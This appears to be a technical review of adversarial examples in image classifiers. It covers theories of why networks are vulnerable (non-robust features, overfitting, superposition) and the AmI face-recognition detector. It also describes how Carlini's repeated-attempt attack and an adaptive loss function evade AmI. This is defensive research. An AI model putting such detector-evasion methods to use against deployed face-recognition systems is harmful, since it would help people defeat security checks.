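In a spam filter the features are words, so a person can see what the spammer changed and why it worked. An image classifier learns its own features from pixels, and the changes that fool it usually look like faint noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these small changes can reverse patterns in the data that people don't notice but that really do predict the label. On their account, a model learns to rely on these patterns along with the ones people use, because training reinforces any pattern that improves accuracy.

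This account suggests that reweighting might help, since a defender could lower the influence of the brittle patterns. It also implies that doing so would reduce accuracy on unaltered images, because those patterns help classify them.

### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues use the word "feature" more broadly than attribution methods do. For them, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal in a photograph looks. They scale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1, and consider two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

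$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho .$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after the attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma ,$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$.

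For a linear feature, the attacker can reduce the correlation with the label by $\epsilon$ times the dual norm of the feature's weights, as in the earlier analysis of spam filters. Suppose one feature has a correlation of 0.6, which the attacker can reduce by 0.2, and another has a correlation of 0.9, which the attacker can reduce by 1.5. Under attack, the correlations become 0.4 and −0.6, so the feature that was more useful now points to the wrong class.

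Ordinary training takes no account of this difference. In the simplest case, the classifier adds up weighted features and minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[y\Big(b + \sum_f w_f\, f(x)\Big)\Big],$$

which depends only on how useful each feature is on clean data. Adversarial training puts the worst-case change inside the expectation, so relying on a non-robust feature raises the loss.

### Training on robust features alone

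Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the brittle ones. Ilyas and colleagues therefore used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

1. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with a Euclidean limit of 0.5.
2. For each training image $x$, they picked another training image at random. They altered it over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activations as $x$ in the network's last layer before the output.
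3. They gave the altered image the label of $x$ and trained a new network on the resulting dataset in the ordinary way.

Matching the activations preserves the features that the robust network uses. All other features come from the randomly chosen starting image, so they are unrelated to the label. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. They also tried starting from random noise instead of an image. The table shows accuracy on the original test images.

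| Training | Clean | Attack within 0.25 | Attack within 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust filter, started from images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, robust filter, started from noise | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Ordinary, ordinary filter, started from images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

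Changing only the data raised accuracy under the smaller attack from about 4% to 48%. The 48% figure is probably not an artefact of a weak attack, because running PGD for up to 2,500 steps, or with a different loss function, lowered accuracy by no more than two percentage points. The control network, which learned from the features of an ordinary network, had almost no robustness.

Still, filtering the data was much less effective than adversarial training, especially under the larger attack. Part of the shortfall arises because the network was trained on filtered images but tested on ordinary ones. Under the smaller attack, its accuracy was 62% on filtered test images and 48% on ordinary ones. Filtering also requires a network that has already been adversarially trained, so it is more useful as evidence about the cause of vulnerability than as a practical defence.

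### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues then asked whether non-robust features are enough to classify images. They applied a small PGD perturbation to each training image to make an ordinary network assign it to a target class, then relabelled the image with that class. For example, they might alter a photograph of a cat until the network classified it as a deer and then label it "deer", although people would still see a cat.

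In one version they picked the target class at random. In the other they always used the next class on the list, so every cat was labelled "deer". They trained a new network on each dataset and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels. Besides CIFAR-10, they used Restricted ImageNet, which groups photographs of animals into nine broad classes.

| Labels in the training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
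|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the more striking next-class experiment, the network classified 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and gave the next class for only 16.2%. If it had learned from visible shapes, it would have labelled cats as deer and got almost every test image wrong. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, the new network classified 5.8% correctly and gave the next class for 65.5%. So the useful information was in the perturbations that fool ordinary networks.

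The same idea could explain transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool others. Independently trained models would pick up similar non-robust features because they learn from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the next-class dataset. Adversarial examples made for the original ResNet-50 more often fooled the architectures that learned more from this dataset.

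### Objections from the Distill discussion

The online journal Distill published several responses to the paper in 2019, and the original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

One concern was that the perturbations might contain faint traces of robust features. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. If the labels are assigned at random, the feature is uncorrelated with them at first, but the attack moves it 0.1 towards each assigned label, creating a weak correlation that a new network can learn from. If the cat and dog labels are swapped instead, the attack moves the feature of a cat relabelled as a dog only from 1 to 0.9, so the feature still indicates a cat, contrary to the new label.

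In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this effect by training a linear model on ten robust features. The model reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained on the random labels, but only 6.81%, worse than guessing, when trained on the next-class labels. Goh compared the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, but that figure matches the result for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure was 63.3%, so leakage may explain a larger share of the random-label result than his comparison suggests. The leakage objection does not apply to the next-class result, and Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed that dataset partly to rule leakage out.

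Eric Wallace suggested that the new network might just be copying the old one through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the experiment also worked when the two networks had different architectures, so the new network could not have been copying weights. If it was copying useful features, that was consistent with their original claim.

The most serious objection came from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), which built adversarial examples that contain no learnable features. Nakkiran's attack searches for a change that fools one network while ten others, trained separately on the same task, still give the correct answer. He then repeated the next-class experiment. The table shows his results on CIFAR-10, where each pixel value could change by up to 8/255.

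| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network it was made for | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Correct answers after next-class training | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Next-class answers after next-class training | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's examples fooled their target almost every time, yet they barely transferred, and a new network learned nothing useful from them. His PGD results also weaken a point stressed by Engstrom and colleagues, that networks trained on the next-class data relied more on non-robust features than on robust ones. Nakkiran's network relied more on robust features, giving the next class more often than the correct one. Which features a network relies on more therefore seems to depend on details such as the type and size of the attack.

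Nakkiran also built a task whose data contain no brittle pattern. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when he trained a ResNet18 network until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, a change of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

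Nakkiran considers the definition of a non-robust feature empty, because every robust feature has a non-robust twin that takes the same values on all natural data. For example, the twin could be the robust feature plus a large multiple of some pixel pattern that never occurs in real images. The two behave identically until an attacker introduces the pattern. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, raised the related problem that the definition also covers a robust useful feature combined with a fragile useless one. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this, but pointed out that such a feature could not explain the next-class result, because the attack would flip only the useless part and the network would learn to link the robust part with the wrong label.

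They also clarified that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, or that the dataset is the only cause. They claimed that fixing errors such as overfitting won't remove the problem as long as models still learn useful but brittle patterns. The experiments support this narrower claim, but don't show how much of a given model's vulnerability comes from such patterns.

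### How weak features can outvote a strong one

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had already described a simple case in which non-robust features improve accuracy and destroy robustness. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ features is a random number with variance 1 whose average leans slightly towards the label:

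$$x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

With $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy and a single weak feature gives about 51%. But the average of all the weak features has a mean of $0.03\,y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.9% of the time.

Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$. Shifting every weak feature by that amount moves their average from $0.03\,y$ to $-0.03\,y$, so a classifier that uses the average is right only about 0.1% of the time. The strong feature also moves by 0.06, but its sign stays the same.

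Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid the conflict in this setting. If its error on clean data is at most $\delta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, because the attacker can make an input from class +1 look exactly like one from class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. A highly accurate classifier must assign such inputs to class −1, so it misclassifies the attacked ones. The attacked inputs can occur with probability as high as $p$ and the natural ones with probability $1-p$, which gives the ratio $p/(1-p)$ in the bound.

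On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern with linear classifiers. Standard training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave them none. They also produced a robust classifier by using standard training on only the pixels most correlated with the label. Adding more pixels increased accuracy but reduced robustness. This is direct evidence that removing features can replace adversarial training in a simple case, although they selected the pixels by correlation, not by attribution.

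Researchers disagree about whether the toy model represents real images. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the attack doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. In the version above, an attacked input usually has 10,000 features that point weakly to the other class and one that points strongly to the original. The other class is then far more likely under the toy model's probabilities, so a classifier that chooses it is arguably correct. The objection fails if people judge the true class by the strong feature alone, as they may do with images.

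*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. Nearly identical images from different classes are so rare that the standard test sets contain none, so a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust on those sets. The loss of accuracy would then come from current training methods. Tsipras and colleagues accept that this is possible, but add that existing models might rely on brittle features even where a better classifier exists.

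### Adversarial training shrinks the weights of weak features

In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020) show how one step of adversarial training changes the weight of a weak feature. Their theorem covers single-layer models, such as logistic regression, and attacks that change each feature by up to $\epsilon$. They define the strength of feature $i$ as its average agreement with the label, $a_i = \mathbb{E}[y x_i]$, after centring the feature between the two classes.

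Consider a feature that is independent of the others within each class and has a non-zero weight $w_i$. If $\bar\Delta_i$ is the average change in the weight during one training step, then

$$\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\,\bar\Delta_i \;\le\; \bar g\,\big(\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\,a_i - \epsilon\big),$$

where $\bar g \ge 0$ is the average slope of the loss. A negative left-hand side means that the weight moves towards zero. This happens on average when the feature's strength is below $\epsilon$, assuming $\bar g$ is positive, and faster the further below it lies.

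In the example above, each weak feature has a strength of 0.03 and the attacker's limit is 0.06, so the bracket is −0.03 and the weight shrinks. The strong feature has a strength of $2p - 1 = 0.9$, so the bracket is 0.84 and the theorem doesn't imply that its weight shrinks. The theorem describes the average change in a single training step and doesn't guarantee what the final weights will be. Chalasani and colleagues did not prove it for deep networks.

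In a single-layer model, the Integrated Gradients score of each feature is proportional to its weight times its distance from the baseline. Smaller weights on weak features therefore produce sparser attributions, in which a few features account for most of the total. Chalasani and colleagues also proved that, for these models, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the largest change in attribution that an attacker could cause.

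They also tested for sparser attributions in convolutional networks. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is low when attributions are even and approaches 1 when a few features hold nearly all of the total. The table shows how much the average index for Integrated Gradients rose compared with ordinary training. It also includes models trained with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, the usual way to make weights sparse.

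| Dataset | Rise in index, adversarial training | Loss of clean accuracy | Rise in index, weight penalty | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom (edible or poisonous) | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase (email) | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

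On the last two datasets, the models were logistic regressions, and the weight penalty worked almost as well as adversarial training. The penalty had much less effect in the image networks, so adversarial training must change something besides the sparsity of the weights in those networks.

These measurements cover only clean accuracy and sparseness, so they don't show that sparse attributions make a network robust. Melis and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Android apps, where more even attributions were associated with greater robustness. The dual-norm argument could explain the difference, since the two attackers worked under different limits.

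### Measuring contributions with Shapley values

Shapley values measure a feature's effect on a single decision, rather than its correlation with the label across a whole dataset. Chen, Ren and Yan (2022), in *Rethinking and Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied them to frequency components, the coarse and fine patterns that add up to an image. They found that the same component can help the correct decision on one image and harm it on another. This counts against a fixed rule such as filtering out all the fine, high-frequency detail, even though networks are commonly thought to be vulnerable because they rely on such detail, which people ignore.

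Other work looks at how features act together. For two features $i$ and $j$ and a set $S$ of other features that are present, the interaction is

$$f(S \cup \{i,j\}) - f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S \cup \{j\}) + f(S).$$

This quantity is zero in a linear model, where each feature adds the same amount regardless of which others are present. Averaging it over sets $S$ of a given size gives the interaction of that order. Ren and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, reported that attacks mainly disrupt high-order interactions, which depend on many other features being present. They linked the robustness of adversarially trained networks to low-order interactions. If so, a ranking of individual features could miss much of the damage, because it combines interactions of every order into one score per feature.

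### Removing contributions with unrelated images

In *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2021) tried to lower the weights of non-robust features without identifying them. They added images from outside the task's classes to the training data and labelled each one with equal probability for every class, so that the network would learn that nothing in these images should favour any class. If the added images share non-robust features with the original training data, those features should lose influence.

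The theory resembles the Tsipras model. The added images contain the weak features but have no consistent value for the strong one. When the strong feature already has a positive weight, Lee and colleagues show that adversarial training on these images produces average gradients of roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda \;\text{ for the strong feature,} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta + \lambda) \;\text{ for each weak one.}$$

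Here $\lambda$ measures how far the attack moves a feature, and $\eta$ measures how strongly the weak features vary together. Training subtracts the gradient, so the weights of both kinds of feature fall, but those of the weak features fall faster. Training on the real data has to restore the strong feature's weight, so the balance between the two sets of images matters.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training with separate terms for clean errors and for inputs near the decision boundary.

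| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 87.48% | 49.92% | 48.29% |
| Adversarial (PGD) with added images | 86.63% | 56.77% | 49.98% |
| TRADES | 85.24% | 55.69% | 52.83% |
| TRADES with added images | 86.76% | 59.66% | 54.63% |

With PGD training, the added images improved robust accuracy by 6.85 points under PGD but only 1.69 points under AutoAttack. With TRADES training, the gains were 3.97 and 1.80 points. Most of the apparent benefit under PGD therefore disappears under the stronger AutoAttack test, and the method depends on adversarial training for most of its robustness. The remaining gain is consistent with the theory but doesn't show that the added images acted by removing non-robust features, since extra training data could help in other ways.

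### Superposition

A more recent explanation looks for the cause inside the network. A layer with 500 neurons may represent thousands of features, each as a direction in the space of the layer's activations. Only 500 directions can be at right angles to one another, so some of the features must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. If the activation vector is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction (of length 1), then reading off feature $j$ gives

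$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum is interference from other features. It usually stays small because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many together. If 100 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, raising each one by only 0.05 increases the target's reading by 0.5.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that small networks became more vulnerable as they packed more features into each dimension, but was hesitant to extend this explanation to real networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggested that this packing, called superposition, might be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition, and vulnerability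 generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network they examined as in its robust counterpart.

The evidence from a full-sized network is weaker. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18 that had been adversarially trained against attacks of different sizes. They could not measure superposition directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of active features. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks, as expected if those networks had less superposition. But if a network has stopped using thousands of weak features, its activations should also be easier to reconstruct, so the account of Ilyas and colleagues could explain the result equally well.

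Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied a task in which the correct class is the one with the most evidence in the input. Because they could recompute the correct answer after every attack, they knew that a successful attack had caused a real mistake. Their linear network had to squeeze the evidence through a narrow layer. They derived the most effective change to the input from the layer's geometry:

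$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j),$$

where $W_e$ maps the input to the narrow layer, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions for the original and target classes. Without overlap, the attack would change only the evidence for those two classes. With overlap, it can also use evidence for unrelated classes.

The changes that PGD found closely matched this prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. This is not very surprising, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two class scores, and PGD follows gradients. The transfer results are more informative. The share of attacks that transferred between separately trained networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. Stevinson and colleagues also report the predicted patterns in image classifiers with a narrow layer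 inserted before the output. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause vulnerability, and present their explanation as a complement to earlier ones.

### What the accounts predict about reweighting

If useful but brittle patterns cause most of the vulnerability, lowering their weights should improve robustness and reduce clean accuracy. In the Tsipras example, masking all 10,000 weak features lowers clean accuracy from 99.9% to 95% and raises robust accuracy from nearly zero to 95%. Masking only the ten with the highest attributions would change almost nothing. Attributions on clean images also wouldn't show which features are brittle, since they measure a feature's contribution rather than how easily an attacker can exploit it.

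People may not recognise the right features. Ilyas and colleagues argue that explanations can't be both faithful to a model and meaningful to people while the model relies on non-robust features. An attribution map that looks like noise might therefore be accurate, and masking the parts that look meaningless would remove real evidence for the correct class.

If the vulnerability instead comes from overfitting of the kind that Nakkiran demonstrated, the weaknesses would vary between separately trained networks, so a mask designed for one would do little for another. Better training, such as stopping earlier, could remove these weaknesses without a loss of clean accuracy. A simple test of both accounts is to apply the same input mask to several independently trained networks and see whether it protects them all.

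Superposition makes reweighting difficult mainly because features can't be turned down separately. Setting one direction to zero weakens every feature that overlaps with it by a fraction equal to the square of the overlap, so a feature loses 1% of its strength at an overlap of 0.1 and about half at 0.7. The attacker can also reach the same target through other overlapping features, so masking a few features helps only if they account for most of the interference.

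## Strengthening face-attribute neurons: the AmI detector and its retests

If a network is vulnerable because it relies on patterns that people don't notice, a defender could try giving more weight to the features that people do recognise. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) did this for face recognition in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*. Their detector, AmI, runs every photograph through the original network and through what they call the attribute-steered model, a copy in which neurons linked to the eyes, nose and mouth have more influence and most other strongly active neurons have less. If the two identify different people, AmI rejects the photograph as adversarial.

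Tao and colleagues illustrate the idea with a photograph of the actress Isla Fisher. After a small attack, VGG-Face, a widely used face-recognition network, identified her as the actor A.J. Buckley, although her eyes, nose and mouth looked the same. Tao and colleagues reasoned that the wrong answer must have come from neurons unrelated to the visible parts of the face. Weakening those neurons should therefore change the network's answer for an attacked photograph but not for an ordinary one, where the visible face supports the answer.

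AmI flags attacks but does not correct them, so its performance is measured by its detection rate, the share of adversarial examples it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of ordinary photographs it flags by mistake. Other detectors identify attacks from the pattern of the attributions, whereas AmI uses its explanation only to choose which neurons to reweight.

### Finding the neurons for eyes, nose and mouth

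The features in this case are neurons. In the convolutional layers AmI treats each channel as one neuron, so the first layer of VGG-Face has 64. Tao and colleagues call a neuron a witness for a part of the face if its activation changes when that part changes and stays much the same when that part stays the same. They found the witnesses for the nose as follows, and did the same for the left eye, right eye and mouth:

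1. A program outlined the parts of the face in a base photograph, and a person labelled the outlines.
2. They replaced the nose with noses from other people's photographs. A neuron passed this substitution test if its activation changed by more than the median change in its layer.
3. They pasted the original nose onto other people's faces. A neuron passed this preservation test if its activation differed from that on the base photograph by no more than the median.
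4. They kept the neurons that passed both tests, using ten base photographs and a majority vote.

If $f_j(x)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on the base photograph $x$, the two conditions are

$$|f_j(x) - f_j(x_{\text{new nose}})| > \text{median}, \qquad |f_j(x) - f_j(x_{\text{same nose}})| \le \text{median}.$$

Each test rules out neurons that the other accepts. A neuron that responds to skin colour may pass the substitution test by reacting to a new nose, but it fails the preservation test because it also reacts when the rest of the face changes. A neuron that hardly responds to anything passes the preservation test but fails the substitution test. Tao and colleagues swapped noses instead of covering them with a black or white rectangle, because covering a nose shows which neurons respond to its presence, and presence doesn't help distinguish people.

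In every layer, the procedure left fewer than 20 witnesses for each part of the face. One layer of 512 channels, for example, had 15 for the left eye, 10 for the right eye, 17 for the nose and 12 for the mouth, with some overlap.

Tao and colleagues checked the witnesses by training a small classifier to tell from these neurons' activations whether an image contained a given part of the face. On test images from VGG-Face's own collection, it was right 93.5% to 99% of the time, depending on the part. A classifier using the 4,096 neurons of the layer normally used as VGG-Face's description of a face was right 83% to 95.5% of the time. The witnesses also did better on a second collection, though by a smaller margin. But this test measures whether the witnesses detect that a part is present, and Tao and colleagues had rejected presence as a basis for recognising people.

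Neither test for witnesses uses the network's decision, so witnesses are not attributions in the strict sense. A neuron's activation could track the shape of the nose closely and have almost no effect on which person the network identifies.

The tests also use only real faces and combinations of them. A neuron may track the nose on all of these and still respond strongly to faint noise that an attacker adds. Nakkiran similarly points out that a robust feature can have a non-robust twin that behaves identically on natural data. An attack might leave the nose looking the same while changing the activations of its witnesses, and strengthening the witnesses would then amplify the attack.

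### How AmI changes the activations

Let $v$ be the activation of a neuron, and let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the witnesses' activations in the same layer. AmI weakens every non-witness neuron whose activation is above $\mu$:

$$v' = e^{-\frac{v-\mu}{\alpha\sigma}}\, v .$$

It strengthens every witness:

$$v' = \epsilon v + \Big(1 - e^{-\frac{v-\min}{\beta\sigma}}\Big)\, v .$$

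Here $\epsilon$ is a strengthening factor, not the limit on an attack, and $\min$ is a minimum activation, although it is unclear from the paper which neurons this minimum covers. The published settings are $\alpha = 100$, $\epsilon = 1.15$ and $\beta = 60$. Tao and colleagues chose $\epsilon$ and $\beta$ using 100 ordinary photographs that were not in the test set. The list of witnesses is fixed, but AmI recalculates the multipliers for each photograph.

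Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 in a layer where the witnesses have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the minimum is 0. AmI multiplies the activation by $e^{-8/100} \approx 0.923$ if the neuron is not a witness, and by $1.15 + (1 - e^{-10/60}) \approx 1.304$ if it is. With $\beta = 5$, the witness multiplier rises to $1.15 + (1 - e^{-2}) \approx 2.015$, and the non-witness multiplier stays the same.

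| | Published setting, $\beta = 60$ | $\beta = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Activation of 10 in a witness becomes | 13.04 | 20.15 |
| Activation of 10 in another neuron becomes | 9.23 | 9.23 |
| Ratio between the two | 1.41 | 2.18 |

So a smaller $\beta$ strengthens the witnesses more. Their multiplier lies between 1.15 and 2.15, and in this example it is near the bottom at $\beta = 60$ and near the top at $\beta = 5$. AmI applies the formulas layer by layer, so the changes can build up through the network. The weakening is milder. With $\alpha = 100$, it halves a neuron's activation only if that activation is about 69 standard deviations above the witnesses' mean.

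AmI also distorts the non-witness channels in the pooling layers, to disturb whatever fine patterns the attack relies on. It crops the edges of each feature map and stretches the rest back to full size. In one layer, for example, a 28 × 28 map is cropped to 24 × 24 before being stretched back. Tao and colleagues count this step as part of weakening, which makes their ablations harder to interpret.

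### Detection rates and ablations

Tao and colleagues generated 100 adversarial examples for each of seven attacks on VGG-Face. Two attacks added a visible patch or pair of glasses to the face. Three were versions of the C&W attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, one each limiting the number of changed pixels, the Euclidean distance from the original image and the largest change to any pixel. The other two were FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in smaller steps. For the patch, glasses and C&W attacks, the team tried two different target identities.

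On average, AmI detected 94% of the adversarial examples and wrongly flagged 9.91% of ordinary photographs. On 1,000 photographs from another collection, CelebA, its false-positive rate was 8.97%. Feature squeezing, an earlier detector used for comparison, reduces an image's colour depth, smooths it and checks whether the network's answer changes. It detected 55% of the attacks, with a false-positive rate of 23.32%.

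AmI's false-positive rate of near 10% is a serious limitation where attacks are rare. If 100 of every 10,000 photographs were adversarial, AmI would flag 94 of them but also about 981 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so only 9% of its warnings would be correct.

The table shows the detection rates with parts of the method removed, averaged over the attacks of each type.

| Version | False positives | Patches | Glasses | C&W | FGSM and BIM |
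|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AmI | 9.91% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 96.8% | 90.5% |
| Weakening only | 7.87% | 95.5% | 73.5% | 93.5% | 86.5% |
| Strengthening only | 2.33% | 13.5% | 17.5% | 90.7% | 43.5% |
| Witnesses from substitution only | 20.41% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.8% | 80.5% |
| Witnesses from preservation only | 30.61% | 92.5% | 72.0% | 96.7% | 88.0% |

Weakening alone accounted for most of AmI's detection of patch attacks, while strengthening the witness neurons alone detected few of them. Strengthening alone was effective only against the C&W attacks. This casts some doubt on the idea that AmI works by emphasising recognisable parts of the face, since its most effective step is weakening all the other neurons.

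In the NeurIPS reviews of *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018), one reviewer asked why strengthening alone failed against patches and glasses, since only the ratio between witnesses and other neurons should matter. One possible answer is that AmI also crops and stretches the non-witness channels, which strengthening the witnesses can't reproduce. Tao and colleagues did not test this step separately from the weakening formula. The formula changes most activations very little, so cropping may account for much of the detection.

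The choice of witnesses affected false positives more than detection. Witnesses chosen by substitution alone detected 95% of attacks on average, slightly more than the full method, but doubled the false positives. When Tao and colleagues left out the witnesses for the nose, average detection fell only from 94% to 93%, while false positives rose from 9.91% to 27.41%. These extra false positives mean that AmI's overall performance depends heavily on the choice of witnesses, although Tao and colleagues considered it robust to that choice because the losses in detection were small.

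None of these ablations compared the witnesses with a random set of neurons of the same size, so AmI may detect attacks simply because many adversarial examples stop working when anything inside the network changes.

### Carlini's attack

Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, reduced AmI's detection rate to zero. The attack chooses a wrong identity at random and uses only the original network to generate a high-confidence adversarial example for it. It then checks whether the steered network gives the same wrong answer. If it does, AmI lets the image through; otherwise, the attack starts again. The attack succeeded on every image after a median of 25 attempts, changing no pixel by more than 0.01 on a scale of 0 to 1.

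This conflicts less with the published detection rates than it may seem to. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a median of 25 attempts would imply a chance of about 2.7%, so AmI would catch about 97% of single attempts. Tao and colleagues reported detecting 97% to 100% of examples from the C&W attack with the same type of limit. The calculation is only a rough guide because images differ in difficulty, but it suggests that the repeated attempts explain much of the gap between the two results.

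Whether an attacker can make that many attempts depends on the threat model. An attacker with a copy of the detector can test every candidate in private and submit only one that works, but an attacker limited to the live system would leave a record of rejected photographs. If the system locked the attacker out after three attempts, and each had the 2.7% chance of success estimated above, the attack would succeed about 8% of the time. The usual assumption that the attacker knows the defence better fits the case of private testing.

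Carlini complained that the AmI paper contains no threat model and makes no specific claim about robustness, which made it hard to evaluate its security properly. Tao and colleagues told him privately that they had meant a limit of 0.01, which he describes as three times lower than in almost all earlier work. The NeurIPS reviewers asked about the use of only ten photographs, the choice of face attributes and the paper's loose language, but they did not ask for a threat model or an adaptive attack.

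Detection also depends on how confidently the network gives the wrong answer. The C&W attack that minimises the Euclidean size of the change can produce images just across the decision boundary. If the wrong name leads the right one by 0.1 points, and AmI's changes shift the scores by 2 points in favour of the right name, the steered network gives a different answer from the original and AmI flags the image. An attacker can avoid this, without knowing which neurons AmI has changed, by continuing until the wrong name leads by 5 points. It then still leads by 3 after the shift, and AmI misses the attack.

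The same weakness had appeared in other detectors. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, studied ten of them and found that many missed adversarial examples even when the attacker didn't know about the detector. An attacker who targeted a specific detector could evade every one of the ten. For this they wrote the need to fool the detector into the attack's loss function. Against AmI, a simple version would be

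$$\min_\delta \; L\big(f(x+\delta), t\big) + L\big(f_s(x+\delta), t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.01,$$

where $t$ is a wrong identity, $f$ is the original network and $f_s$ the steered one. AmI's formulas shouldn't obstruct the gradients, because the multipliers change continuously with the activations. Even the threshold for weakening causes no jump, since the multiplier is exactly 1 at $v = \mu$. Carlini did not run an adaptive attack, but expected one to need far less computation and to succeed just as often. He gave two reasons for using the weaker attack. It shows that AmI fails even against an attacker who ignores it, and he did not want to work in Caffe, the software framework in which its authors had written it.

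Carlini's conclusion covers untargeted attacks, in which any wrong identity will do. Such an attack is enough for someone who wants to avoid being recognised. Impersonating a particular person is harder, because the attacker can't keep trying different identities until one works. His result doesn't show how often impersonation would succeed against AmI.

### Attempts to reproduce the published results

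Six years after Carlini's test, Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, reran AmI with the released code and data. At the published setting of $\beta = 60$, AmI's detection rates were far below those in the original paper. Ma and Ye then adjusted $\beta$ separately for each attack until the rates matched the original ones.

| Attack | Published detection rate | Retest, $\beta = 60$ | $\beta$ that matched the published rate |
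|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first identity as target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Patch, next identity as target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Glasses, first identity as target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Glasses, next identity as target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

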